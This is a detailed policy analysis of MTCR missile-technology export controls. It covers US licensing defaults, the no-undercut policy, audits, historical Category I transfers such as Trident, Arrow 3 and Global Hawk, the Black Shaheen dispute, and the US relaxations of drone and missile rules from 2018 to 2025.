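A US policy change in 2000 supports the first reason. The United States required licences for all exports to certain Indian and Pakistani organisations, even for goods on no control list. In March 2000 it changed the default for these unlisted goods from a policy of denial to a presumption of approval. The Commerce Department's *Missile Technology* (2001) records that missile-related applications doubled, from 469 in fiscal 1999 to 942 in fiscal 2000, and attributes this partly to the new policy. About a third of the fiscal 2000 applications were for these unlisted goods.

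The change was larger than a move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and it did not account for the whole increase. But it is good evidence that a default affects who applies as well as who succeeds. A low refusal rate therefore cannot show that a default is lenient, since a government with a policy of denying every request might report no refusals because exporters saw no point in applying.

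The catch-all cases of 2005 also suggest that officials were willing to refuse when they saw a reason. A warning sign about the buyer or the end use usually prompted these applications, and officials refused about a quarter of the ones they decided. They may have seen few reasons to refuse listed goods, since the most doubtful sales never reached them and many of the rest were to allies.

### Denial notices and the no-undercut policy

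When the United States refuses a licence for an item on the MTCR Annex, it notifies the other partners. Under the "no undercut" policy, they have agreed to consult the United States before approving the same or a similar item for the same end user. The policy keeps a refused buyer from simply turning to the next supplier, and it reassures the company that lost the sale that a foreign competitor will not automatically get it.

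The MTCR describes the policy only as a duty to consult before considering an export that another partner has denied. A partner could therefore consult Washington about an American denial, disagree with its reasons and approve the sale. American documents sometimes overstate the policy as a commitment to honour other partners' denials.

Case-by-case review depends on these notices more than a presumption of denial does. Partners applying a presumption of denial are likely to give the same buyer similar answers even if they don't communicate. In case-by-case review, two careful officials can weigh the same factors and disagree, particularly if only one has seen intelligence about the buyer, so a buyer refused by one partner can keep trying others.

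An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose five countries make a suitable mixer, and each would independently refuse a doubtful buyer 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so a buyer who tries them all has about a 67 per cent chance of getting a mixer. If every country treated the first refusal as final, the buyer's chance would fall to 20 per cent. If a presumption of denial made each country refuse 98 per cent of the time, the buyer's chance would be about 10 per cent even if the countries shared no information. Real governments see some of the same evidence, so their decisions are not independent, and the differences would be smaller.

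The policy does not cover catch-all denials of goods outside the Annex, although many countries consider them in practice, according to the FAQs. In 2005 the United States refused seven times as many exports under catch-all controls as it did for listed items, so most of its missile-related denials that year fell outside the policy. Suppliers outside the regime, such as China, have no duty under it to consult.

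Deterrence leaves another gap in what partners know. If an exporter drops a sale after an informal warning, this helps keep refusals low, but BIS has no denial to report, and the other partners may never learn that the buyer was looking for a mixer.

### Audits of the reviewers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the MTCR and three other export control regimes. *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002) found that the regimes often lacked the basic information needed to judge whether they were working. Members did not report licensing information completely or on time, and the regimes lacked information on when and how members put agreed changes into effect. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether two members would decide the same application alike.

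*GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak*, Boese's account of the audit, reports that government and outside experts nevertheless believed the regimes had kept dangerous goods from troublesome governments. GAO considered the regimes' effect difficult to measure.

GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) examined whether exporters and foreign buyers of cruise missile and drone technology were complying with the conditions on approved transfers. The Commerce and Defense Departments partly agreed with its recommendations. The State Department would not carry out the assessment GAO wanted, but promised to pay special attention to the need for more checks.

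The best evidence on individual decisions comes from an audit of BIS's China licensing. The Commerce Department OIG (2024), the department's internal watchdog, judged that licensing officers had adequately reduced the risk of inappropriate approvals between fiscal 2018 and 2022. Over that period, they decided 24,048 China applications and approved 17,801, or about three-quarters. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, the auditors checked 76 of the approvals and found none that broke the rules.

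The audit found no errors in 76 cases, which is only partly reassuring. If the sample was random, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent, or roughly 700 approvals. The audit covered goods of every kind and tested whether officers had followed the regulations, but an officer can follow section 742.5 and still misjudge what counts as a material contribution. The audit also examined only approvals, so it cannot show whether BIS refused exports that it should have allowed.

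## When have governments approved Category I transfers, and how did they justify it?

Governments have approved Category I exports mainly to close allies. The known cases include submarine-launched nuclear missiles, missile interceptors, large surveillance drones and a stealthy cruise missile. The exporters gave different reasons, and sometimes gave none in public. From September 1993 until January 2025, the United States also followed its own policy, which was stricter than the Guidelines.

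### The US policy of September 1993

Under the policy's main rules, as Van Diepen describes them, the United States did not export Category I items to countries outside the MTCR. It also did not "encourage" partners' own military missile programmes unless it had supported them before the regime began in 1987, so it generally supplied only the British and French strategic forces. It applied the same cut-off to space rockets and generally supplied only the European Space Agency and Japan.

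Under the White House's public fact sheet, *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993), the United States would keep a strong presumption of denial against exporting complete space launchers or their major components to any country. It would not support launcher programmes outside the regime. It would not encourage new programmes in regime partner countries, but it would consider exports of controlled items for partners' peaceful launch programmes case by case. Read together, these rules kept the presumption for Category I items and made it easier for partners to obtain components.

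The White House doubted that new launchers made economic sense. This mattered for security because a country that could not recover its costs by launching satellites might try to do so by selling the technology. Bowen describes an earlier RAND study for the Pentagon that used Brazil's launcher as its example and called the economics "miserable".

The policy was a relaxation, though it looks strict. According to Bowen, the United States had previously presumed denial for all MTCR-controlled items, even when the buyer was a partner. The Clinton administration wanted to give countries such as Brazil and South Africa a reason to join. Senators John McCain and Jeff Bingaman objected, and some critics said the regime was turning into a "missile supermarket". Brazil kept its satellite launcher when it joined in 1995, so it became eligible to import technology for a rocket the partners had obstructed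 for years.

The 1987 cut-off made a programme's history matter more than its risk. Britain's missile force qualified for American help because it had received it before the MTCR existed, but an equally reliable partner starting a missile programme in 1995 would not have qualified.

### Polaris, Trident and Tomahawk for the United Kingdom

Under a 1963 sales agreement, the United States supplied Britain with Polaris missiles for its nuclear submarines. In the early 1980s the two governments extended the arrangement to the longer-range Trident. Both missiles are far above the Category I threshold, and Britain bought them to carry nuclear warheads. The justification was that the commitment predated the regime, which CSIS describes as allowing existing treaty-based cooperation. Britain was one of the seven founders, and the other six set up the regime on the understanding that such cooperation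 could continue, so they had no later decision to dispute.

The Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile, is harder to explain in this way because Britain ordered it in 1995, eight years after the regime began. *U.S.-Israeli Policy for Exporting Arrow Missile Undecided* (Boese, 2002) lists it with Trident among past American Category I exports to Britain. Washington seems to have based its decision on who the buyer was. Van Diepen told senators in July 2002 that earlier Category I exports had gone either to close allies or to non-military uses, such as the European and Japanese space launchers.

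### Arrow interceptors for Israel, India and Germany

The United States and Israel jointly developed the Arrow to shoot down ballistic missiles. Israel is not an MTCR partner, though it says it follows the Guidelines, so American help with the programme needed an exception to the 1993 policy. Van Diepen again attributes the exception to a prior commitment, because the programme was older than the MTCR, and says the exception came with safeguards. Israel was not an obviously safe recipient, since according to Bowen, Israeli entities had passed missile technology to South Africa, and Israel agreed to follow the Guidelines only after Washington threatened those entities with sanctions.

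An interceptor is in Category I if it could carry 500 kg to 300 km, whatever its intended target. In *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense*, Speier places the Arrow and the large American interceptors in Alaska and California above that threshold. The ship-launched American SM-3 is slightly above it, while the Patriot and most versions of the Russian S-300 are below it.

The concern about interceptors has precedent. Speier points out that China, India, Iran, Iraq and Serbia all based offensive missiles on the SA-2, a Soviet air-defence missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *Complementary or Competitive?*, an Arrow has also been used to simulate an incoming missile for another Arrow to intercept.

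In 2002 the US government was divided over whether to let Israel sell its Arrow missile defence system to India. Israel needed US approval because the system contains American technology. Marshall Billingslea of the Pentagon argued that missile defences are "inherently stabilizing". Van Diepen, then at the State Department, replied that sending Category I rockets to a tense region with two nuclear-armed rivals would be unlike any export the United States had approved before, and would make it harder to object if Russia sold similar technology to Iran.

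That December a presidential directive called for the United States to apply the MTCR in a way that did not impede missile defence cooperation with allies. The directive did not settle the Indian case, and India never bought the Arrow. In 2003 Boese reported in *Proposed Missile Defense Sale to India Still in Limbo* that officials had been reviewing the request for more than a year. A spokesman for Pakistan's embassy said that his country would have to respond to such a sale, possibly by building more missiles. The Washington Institute warned that Russian experts might examine the Arrow, work out how to defeat it and sell the countermeasures to Iran. The MTCR would not prevent this because it does not control most such countermeasures.

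Washington also blocked foreign sales of the Arrow 3, a later version that intercepts missiles above the atmosphere. CSIS blames a restrictive reading of the MTCR and years of State Department opposition, but that may be only part of the reason. Breaking Defense reported during the first Trump administration that the United States had also stopped Israel from selling Iron Dome to South Korea. Iron Dome's interceptor is far too small for Category I, so the presumption of denial cannot explain that refusal. Breaking Defense noted that the Arrow ban suited the administration's wish to promote American exports.

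The ban ended in August 2023, when the State Department approved a sale to Germany. L'Orient Today's *Israel says US okays landmark missile defence deal with Germany* reported that the $3.5 billion sale was the largest defence deal in Israel's history. According to Janes (2023), the German defence ministry wanted to fill a gap in protecting Germany's population and critical infrastructure, and to strengthen NATO's air defences. *Germany to activate Arrow 3 missile shield this week* (Höller, 2025) described the German site as the first outside Israel. *Germany expands its exoatmospheric missile shield with second Arrow-3 deployment* (Höller, 2026) reported that Germany has since planned a second site in Bavaria, with a radar at Kaufbeuren and launchers at nearby Lechfeld.

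India and Germany both wanted the Arrow for defence, so the purpose does not explain why only Germany got it. Germany was an MTCR partner and a NATO ally, while India in 2002 was neither. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made Germany's need more urgent.

### Large American drones for allies

The Congressional Research Service lists four recipients of American Category I drones, all partners in the regime: France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The service gives no dates, but Britain was flying large armed Reaper drones over Afghanistan by 2007, and France ordered its first in 2013. For Germany, Northrop Grumman built the Euro Hawk, a version of its high-altitude Global Hawk that collects radio and radar signals. The company flew it to Manching in Bavaria in July 2011, according to AIN's *US moves reform export control system* (2012).

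The United States was more careful with armed drones than with unarmed ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Else Has Drones* reported in 2012 that the United States had sold armed drones only to Britain, though it planned to arm some drones that Italy already owned. The Guidelines treat large armed and unarmed drones alike.

American officials screened foreign governments before letting them formally request a Category I drone. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages arms sales for the Pentagon, set the requirements in a policy memorandum, *Pre-Letter of Request (LOR) Requirements for Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. A government that failed this screening would probably never appear in the figures for refused exports.

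South Korea's attempt to buy the Global Hawk shows how an ally could overcome the presumption of denial. The United States at first refused. FlightGlobal's *Missile technology restrictions limit exports of UAV* reports that an American official said the country still strongly backed the MTCR and had not changed its policy. The U.S. Embassy in Seoul's *Cable 07SEOUL3438* (2007), a leaked diplomatic message, reports that the United States asked the MTCR plenary in November 2007 to amend Category I so that it could transfer the aircraft, but did not win approval. The cable does not show how many partners were opposed, and a single objection would have been enough to block the amendment.

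The same cable records that Washington had already used its "national discretion" to authorise the Global Hawk for a group it called "NATO-Plus" nations. The embassy wanted the same treatment for South Korea, which it argued was a close ally that the United States could trust with the technology. It also gave a military reason. The United States expected to withdraw its U-2 spy planes from Korea in 2011–12, and its own replacement drones would not cover the peninsula. Korean Global Hawks would send live data to both countries' analysts.

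This kind of reason fits a strong presumption of denial much better than a general appeal to friendship does, because it identifies a task the two militaries could not carry out without the export. Washington eventually agreed. Aviation Week's *S. Korea Can Buy Global Hawks* reported that officials had found a way to supply the drones without breaching the regime, and DSCA (2012) notified Congress that December of a possible sale of four. After the partners declined to change the rule, the United States decided for itself that the rule allowed the sale and approved it.

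### The Black Shaheen dispute

France announced in 1998 that it would sell the Black Shaheen, an air-launched cruise missile, to the United Arab Emirates, which is not an MTCR partner. The missile was an export version of a Franco-British missile called Storm Shadow in Britain and SCALP in France. The United States objected that it was in Category I, but France and Britain went ahead.

While France was still seeking the contract, people close to several MTCR governments told the aviation journalist Douglas Barrie they thought the missile might break the Category I rules, at least in spirit. Britain's defence ministry had already rejected the first design of a rival British missile, the Centaur, because it thought a buyer could extend the range too easily. The Centaur's maker won approval only for a revised version.

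France and Britain calculated that the missile was not in Category I, so they did not claim that this was one of the "rare occasions" for a Category I export. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, they measured its range at sea level and got less than 300 km, while the United States measured it at altitude and got more than 400 km. A jet-powered missile flies farther at altitude because the thinner air creates less drag, so it burns less fuel per kilometre.

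The American method was better for a rule about capability. Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), citing the cruise missile specialist Dennis Gormley, adds that the missile actually flies at high altitude for efficiency. The maker reportedly reduced the fuel load to shorten the missile's range, but US Air Force intelligence still listed the export version's range as more than 250 miles (about 400 km).

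The United States could do little to punish the sale. A 1990 US law imposes sanctions for trade in MTCR items, but Bowen explains that it bars the president from applying them when another member government has authorised the export. The United States therefore worked to change the MTCR's text. In 2002 the partners agreed to measure range along the most fuel-efficient flight path, the definition still in the Annex. The State Department told GAO that the old definitions had reduced the effectiveness of controls and that the new ones would help to settle such questions.

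They did not stop the next sale. Britain appears to have agreed in late 2009 to supply Storm Shadow to Saudi Arabia, which is also outside the regime. British officials had told their American counterparts about the plan as early as October 2006. Arms Control Wonk found almost no public protest, even though the sea-level calculation was no longer available as a defence. It also pointed out that Lockheed Martin could not sell its competing missile under rules that its European rivals were ignoring.

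Exporters can also design a missile to stay just below the Category I threshold. Russia and India gave the range of their BrahMos cruise missile as 290 km. A Russian general, Anatoly Mazurkevich, said Moscow was "not keen" on selling it to other countries, partly because a buyer could easily extend its range. India has since sold it to the Philippines.

### Russian rocket engines for India

The Soviet Union promised in June 1990 to follow the Guidelines. A few months later its space agency, Glavkosmos, agreed to supply the Indian Space Research Organisation with cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make them. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press* dates the contract to 1991 and lists the order as two engines for India's GSLV satellite launcher. Russia inherited the deal when the Soviet Union broke up.

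Moscow maintained that the contract was consistent with its promise. The best argument for this view is that cryogenic engines burn extremely cold liquid fuel that boils away in storage, so a missile that used them could not stand ready to fire for long. *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, notes that no country has fielded a missile with such an engine.

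The Americans and their partners were not persuaded. Large rocket engines are on the Category I list whatever their fuel, and India had a record of moving technology from its civil space programme into missiles. France had once made an argument similar to Russia's, that the regime should not stop exports to peaceful space projects, but the United States convinced it not to supply rocket engine technology to India and Brazil.

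In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both space agencies. The sanctions banned licensed American exports to the agencies, imports from them and US government contracts with them. The United States offered to consider lifting the sanctions if the agencies ended the deal. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) announced that the MTCR partners had all found the deal inconsistent with the Guidelines. Partners rarely reveal their collective judgements. They could also reach this one more easily because Russia did not join the regime until 1995.

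The United States was not entirely consistent on space technology. While it was pressing France and Russia, it let Brazil take back seven rocket casings that an American company had heat-treated. The Pentagon called the return a clear violation, but the State Department considered it compatible with US policy and wanted to support a Brazilian president who favoured non-proliferation.

Sanctions did not stop the engine deal, and the prospect of access to Western space business did more to limit it. The United States would not let Russia enter the commercial launch market or take part in the international space station without a settlement. The two governments reached one in July 1993, which let Russia deliver engines but not the technology to make them. That September, Russia formally committed to export by MTCR standards, according to the White House's *US-Russian Missile Export Controls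 Agreement* (1993). An Indian minister later said the deal covered four engines, with an option for three more, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*.

The United States thus accepted the transfer of Category I engines to India, which was outside the regime, about two months before it adopted a policy of not supporting space launchers in such countries. In return, it tried to block the part of the deal that could have let India produce the engines itself. The Guidelines' absolute ban on exporting production facilities reflects the same priority.

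The settlement may not have kept much of the technology from India. Bowen cites reports that Russia continued the transfers after agreeing to stop and completed 60 to 80 per cent of them. Indian scientists said they had received drawings of the engine. The Indian government set aside 3.35 billion rupees, then about $108 million, to develop its own engine, according to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*.

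Russia and India are now both MTCR partners and are discussing engines again. In December 2025 their leaders signed a statement noting progress in developing and producing rocket engines together. The Moscow Times' *Roscosmos exploring rocket engine sales to India* (2025) describes earlier talks about supplying India and China with engines and technology from the RD-170 family, which powers medium and heavy rockets. The presumption of denial would still apply to such a transfer.

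### The American limits on South Korean missiles

The United States restricted which missiles South Korea, an ally, could build for itself. In a 1979 memorandum, South Korea agreed not to develop missiles with a range above 180 km, supposedly the longest range it needed to defend itself. CSIS also reports a payload limit of 500 kg. In return, South Korea gained access to American components and technology for its missiles.

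By the 1990s South Korea wanted a range limit of 300 km, the MTCR threshold. North Korea's missiles were improving, and South Korea complained that the memorandum was also holding back its civilian rockets. American officials feared the reaction in China, North Korea and Japan, and wanted to see all of South Korea's missile work before they agreed. CSIS dates the new limit to 1997. But Bowen, writing that autumn, described the terms as unsettled, and South Korea announced the change only in January 2001, shortly before it joined the MTCR.

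The two governments raised the range limit again in 2012, to 800 km with a 500 kg payload, which took South Korean missiles well into Category I. They dropped the last limits in 2021. CSIS sees this as recognizing abilities South Korea had already developed.

None of these changes broke the Guidelines, which restrict exports, not domestic production. However, any American export to help with the longer-range missiles would have faced the presumption of denial. It would also have been hard to reconcile with the 1993 US policy of not encouraging partners' newer missile programmes.

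### Which justifications do the Guidelines support?

| Justification | Where governments used it | Support in the Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Prior commitment | Polaris and Trident; American work on Israel's Arrow | No exemption in the text, though a treaty can take precedence |
| Trusted recipient | Tomahawk; large drones; Arrow 3 for Germany | The strongest, through the factors on the recipient and the end use |
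| Defensive purpose | Arrow | Relevant to the end use, but does not lift the presumption |
| Peaceful space use | Russian engines for India | Only if the programme could not contribute to weapons delivery |
| Technical reading | Black Shaheen | None as an exception, since the exporter denies that the rule applies |

How well a prior commitment justifies a transfer depends on the kind of commitment. According to Speier, under international law a policy such as the MTCR cannot override a treaty. Speier was writing about missile defence within NATO, but the reasoning also fits the Polaris and Trident agreement, which concerns particular missiles. It is weaker for the Arrow, because having already started a joint development programme does not create a treaty duty to continue it. This justification should also become less common over time, since few commitments from before 1987 are still in force.

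Of the justifications, trust in the recipient fits the Guidelines best. A long-standing ally can do well on the factors about the buyer and the end use, but friendship with the exporter is not itself a factor. If friendship were enough, Russia could justify sales to its own friends just as easily, which was Van Diepen's fear about Iran. The factors guard against this only if governments judge the buyer by its conduct, including how it has handled earlier imports. CSIS mentions an allegation that Taiwan built a missile in the 1970s from American technology that had reached it through Israel. If that is true, one friendly government passed the technology to another, which used it to start a new missile programme.

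A defensive purpose is a weaker reason to approve a transfer because the presumption applies to Category I items "regardless of their purpose". Speier suggests avoiding the problem by having American forces keep command of interceptors on an ally's territory, since the MTCR does not count these as exports. One site with the largest interceptors could protect almost all of Europe. Germany chose to buy its own system instead, so its case has to rest on trust and NATO's needs.

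Peaceful space use has less support in the Guidelines than it appears to. The original Guidelines, as Ozga quotes them, ruled out impeding national space programmes "as long as such programs could not contribute to nuclear weapons delivery systems". A large satellite launcher can almost always make such a contribution, so the condition removes most of the protection for the biggest rockets. It leaves more room for sounding rockets and individual components.

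Disputed technical readings may damage the regime most. A government that classifies a Category I missile as Category II needs no compelling reason for the sale and avoids the extra duties of an exception. France and Britain may have believed their sea-level figure, but it also spared them from defending the export as an exception. The partners could respond only by tightening the definition for later cases.

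### What partners disclose

The public record is too incomplete to show how often governments have approved Category I exports. Ozga explains that partners keep their meeting records confidential because they share intelligence there, and that they avoid criticising one another in public. The lack of published objections to Arrow 3 or the European drone sales is therefore weak evidence that other partners approved of them.

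The United States discloses more than most governments because it notifies Congress of large arms sales and gives a policy justification, but the public record is still incomplete. The Congressional Research Service's list of countries that received Category I drones omits South Korea, although Global Hawks began arriving there in 2019. The most detailed explanation of why South Korea should have them comes from the leaked embassy cable.

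Transfers by other exporters can be harder to trace. Arms Control Wonk had to piece together the Saudi purchase of Storm Shadow from indirect evidence. An aircraft spotter photographed the missile on a Saudi jet in Britain in April 2007, and that September a Saudi officer told a reporter that his air force hoped to buy weapons of that kind. The arms company BAE later told investors it had £1.2 billion in new orders for a Saudi weapons contract, which industry sources linked to the missile. Neither government had confirmed the sale by May 2011.

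## How has the United States loosened the presumption since 2018?

The United States has relaxed the strong presumption of denial three times since 2018, each time acting alone. In July 2020 it applied the Category II default to slower drones. In January 2025 it gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports to trusted countries. Since September 2025 it has reviewed drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. The MTCR's text, including its ban on exporting production facilities, did not change.

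| Date | Legal form | Technique | What stayed under the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Proposal to the other partners, never adopted | Give slower drones Category II treatment | Everything, because the proposal failed |
| July 2020 and January 2021 | National policy, then a BIS regulation | Give slower drones Category II treatment | Missiles, space launchers and faster drones |
| January 2025 | Presidential memorandum to government agencies | Favour certain recipients | The presumption itself, and most military missile programmes outside the regime |
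| September 2025 | State Department review policy | Compare drones with aircraft instead of missiles | Missiles, space launchers and the control lists |

### The speed threshold that failed to win consensus

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States first raised the treatment of drones in a white paper at the MTCR's 2017 plenary. It made a formal proposal to a meeting of the regime's technical experts in March 2018. Under the proposal, drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h would stay in Category I, but governments would review exports of them as if they were Category II items. Cruise missiles would not qualify at any speed. Buyers would have to give assurances about end use, including a promise not to use the drones to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

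Large surveillance drones and cruise missiles can both meet the MTCR's payload and range threshold. Speed distinguishes them, because all known cruise missiles fly faster than 800 km/h, according to Ford. The proposal took its definition of maximum speed from existing airworthiness standards, so exporters and licensing officers would not have to invent a test.

American diplomats promoted the idea for more than two years, at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries. They made concessions in a revised version, which lowered the threshold to 700 km/h, to leave a wider gap below the speed of cruise missiles, and excluded drones specially designed for stealth. The United States put a revised proposal to the October 2019 plenary in Auckland, but the partners did not reach consensus.

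Ford wrote that many partners had supported the reform, and he blamed its failure on "foot-dragging by some." In a speech published as *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR* (Ford, 2020), he complained that at least one participant, which he did not name, seemed to oppose anything the United States proposed. Russia is an obvious candidate, but the public record does not confirm it.

### July 2020: moving slower drones to the lower tier

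On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted the idea as national policy. State Department spokesperson Ortagus (2020) announced in *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* that the United States would "invoke its national discretion" to treat a selected group of slower Category I drones as Category II. The phrase refers to the Guidelines' rule that the exporting government makes each export decision. Kimball (2020) named the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk among the affected drones in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*.

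This policy was looser than Washington's last offer to its partners because it raised the speed threshold back to 800 km/h. Ford said the lower threshold was unnecessary because the national policy did not apply to cruise missiles, but the 2018 proposal had also excluded them. A simpler explanation is that the United States had offered the lower threshold as a concession to its partners and no longer needed their agreement.

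The Commerce Department had to change its regulations before it could apply the policy to civil drones. BIS's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) did this by adding a note to section 742.5 of the export regulations. The rule took effect on 12 January 2021, the day it was published, without a public comment period. For qualifying drones, officials now ask whether the export will support weapons of mass destruction or military activities contrary to US national security, or whether it risks being diverted to such activities.

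The new note replaced the "material contribution" test for these drones. That test suited them badly because a large drone meets the section's own definition of a missile, so selling one would almost automatically count as a contribution. The note focuses instead on what the buyer will do with the drone.

Exporters still needed a licence. BIS's *UAV Policy Update* explains that the change affected only how officials review applications. BIS expected about 20 more applications a year, partly because the old default might have deterred some exporters. The number was small because American companies made few civil drones of that size.

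The BIS note is less clear than Ford was about keeping the ban on production facilities. It extends case-by-case review to missile-technology items for the "production" of qualifying drones, with no exception for production facilities. An exporter could read it as allowing a request to ship a specially designed assembly line. The Guidelines and Ford's promise both suggest that such a request would be refused, but the regulation would be easier to follow if it stated the ban.

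The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy.

### January 2025: favouring certain recipients

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 28 on 3 January 2025, less than three weeks before leaving office. It told agencies how to apply the MTCR but did not itself amend the export regulations. A White House fact sheet describes "increased flexibility for case-by-case review" of certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers going to "certain partners with strong export control systems". "Partners" here means friendly countries, whether or not they belong to the MTCR.

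The memorandum loosened much of the policy the United States had followed since 1993. As Van Diepen reads it, officials may now approve some Category I exports to countries outside the regime, which they had traditionally refused. They may also help MTCR partners with military missile programmes that began after 1987, and support space launchers in selected countries inside and apparently outside the regime.

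The 2020 policy gave slow drones the lighter review regardless of the buyer, but excluded ballistic missiles even for the closest ally. The memorandum gives more weight to the recipient than to the item, so it can benefit the sale of a missile to a trusted ally but not the sale of a slow drone to a country with poor export controls. The White House did not publish a list of the favoured countries.

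The presumption of denial still applies, at least formally. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who had recently served on the National Security Council, defended the memorandum in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*. They described it as guidance to licensing officials on when an export can overcome the presumption. Guidance of that kind is easier to reconcile with the Guidelines than the blanket exception of 2020, but it leaves open how many approvals can count as "rare occasions".

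The United States also kept its general policy of not supporting Category I military missile programmes in countries outside the MTCR. That policy does not cover space launchers.

The memorandum excludes production facilities, but the fact sheet words the exclusion narrowly. The fact sheet rules out transfers of "complete production facilities" with all the capabilities needed to produce a Category I system independently. The MTCR's ban also covers facilities specially designed for major subsystems, so a plant that made only rocket stages would come under the ban but might not count as "complete". The narrow wording may just be loose drafting, since the fact sheet says the United States will act consistently with the Guidelines, and Van Diepen understood the memorandum to reaffirm the ban in full.

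### September 2025: comparing drones with fighter aircraft

In a further change, the State Department said it will review drone requests "similar to how it reviews requests to export manned fighter aircraft" (quoted in Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The department informed congressional committees of the change on 3 September 2025 and announced it on 15 September. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had approved it.

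The MTCR does not cover manned aircraft, so fighter sales have never faced its presumption of denial. Officials review them case by case under the Conventional Arms Transfer Policy, the general US policy on arms exports. National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025) lists the factors in this review as national security, regional stability, human rights, compliance with the law of war, and the risk of misuse or diversion. Officials can refuse a sale on any of these grounds.

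Tom Karako, who wrote CSIS's critique of the MTCR, traces the argument over the right comparison to the 1970s, before the regime existed, when American officials began to ask whether missiles should be set apart from other conventional arms. During talks with the Soviet Union in 1978–79, the US arms control agency suggested putting ballistic missiles at the top of a list of "weapons of ill repute". The Reagan administration then adopted controls that treated missiles more like the nuclear warheads they might carry than like fighter aircraft.

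Like a manned aircraft, a large surveillance drone takes off from a runway, returns to land, and has a crew, though the crew flies it from the ground. The founders' two reasons for leaving manned aircraft out of the regime now apply to many drones too. A Reaper has little of a missile's speed or surprise, and suppliers outside the regime have made the drone market hard to control. The comparison is less convincing for fast, stealthy drones, because the founders were worried about speed and surprise.

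This was legally the smallest of the changes, because the State Department changed how it reviews requests but not the regulations. According to the National Law Review article, the policy did not alter the US Munitions List, which identifies military goods under State Department control, or the Commerce Department's rules for civil drones. It was likely to matter most when the US government itself sells the equipment to a foreign government.

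Large drones are still in Category I of the MTCR Annex, so the exporter's extra duties for Category I sales still apply. The State Department said the regime "remains an important component of U.S. national security policy", but did not explain how officials would combine those duties with a review like the one used for fighter aircraft.

The new policy's scope is unclear. The department did not publish a speed limit like the one from 2020 or say which models qualified. Lawyers could not tell how it would treat drone subsystems or loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target.

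### The coastguard's drones under each policy

Suppose the large surveillance drones the coastguard wanted in the earlier example fly at 400 km/h. The buyer's country is friendly but outside the regime, and it once lost track of some imported military radios.

Under the 2020 policy, the sale would get case-by-case review because of the drones' speed. Officials would still ask about the radios, but the coastguard would not have to show a compelling need for such a large aircraft. The January 2025 memorandum would help only if Washington found that the country had strong export controls, and the radios might prevent that finding. Under the September 2025 policy, officials would treat the radios as evidence of a diversion risk and consider them alongside the country's human rights record and the effect on its neighbours.

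A jet-powered model that flew at 850 km/h would not qualify under the 2020 policy, though it might be reviewed the way fighter aircraft are. If the country's army wanted a ballistic missile, neither drone policy would apply. The memorandum probably would not help either, because the country is outside the MTCR and the United States still generally does not support such programmes in non-member countries. If the government asked for an assembly line specially designed for the large drones, the United States would have to refuse, because exports of production facilities are banned outright.

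### Are the 1987 parameters obsolete?

Ford argued that the rules on slow drones should be relaxed because payload and range no longer identify the systems the regime's founders feared. Ford also warned that institutions too rigid to adapt "risk shattering".

This view of the danger has some support. The Congressional Research Service cites RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 that played down the risk of hostile buyers turning drones into cruise missiles or using drone technology in such missiles. It also notes that faster delivery vehicles are widely thought to be more effective. But some observers worry that governments or armed groups could use drones to spread chemical or biological agents, and a drone doesn't need to fly at 800 km/h to do that. Ford's argument is therefore stronger for nuclear weapons than for chemical and biological weapons, which the regime has covered since the early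 1990s.

Ford criticized the original rule on the grounds that standards based on "fixed technological parameters" suffer as technology advances. His remedy has the same weakness because it sets another fixed parameter. Five years after he proposed it, the State Department announced a drone policy without a published speed threshold.

### Could relaxing drones lead to relaxing missiles?

Van Diepen warned in a February 2018 speech that easing the rules for drones could legitimise a later decision to ease them for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. Armies increasingly use such missiles in ordinary warfare, so a government could defend exporting them in much the same way as drones.

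Ford's answer was that the reform left missiles under the presumption, which he thought made "good sense" for them.

American policy has since moved in the direction Van Diepen feared. The January 2025 memorandum covers missiles as well as drones. Karako goes further and cites the September 2025 drone policy to argue for relaxing missile controls. The State Department justified that policy by saying that "export controls on missile technology" must keep pace with change, but Karako objects that it applied the change only to drones.

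But the United States might have issued the memorandum even if it had never relaxed its drone rules. Vaddi and Craft attribute the memorandum largely to the war in Ukraine, which showed how many long-range weapons an army can use up, and to threats from Russia, China and North Korea. Van Diepen was warning about the MTCR partners as a group relaxing their rules for missiles, which they have not done.

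### Did allies object?

Ford blamed the failure of the 2018 proposal on a few obstructive partners. Shephard's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reported that close allies had explicitly asked the United States not to reinterpret the regime on its own. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center told Shephard of "great and widespread opposition" among them.

Both accounts could be true, because an ally could support a common speed threshold that bound every partner and still oppose a unilateral one. Ford said it would have been far better for the regime to adopt the proposal. By acting alone, the United States gave up the stricter version it had negotiated, which had a lower speed limit and an exclusion for stealth.

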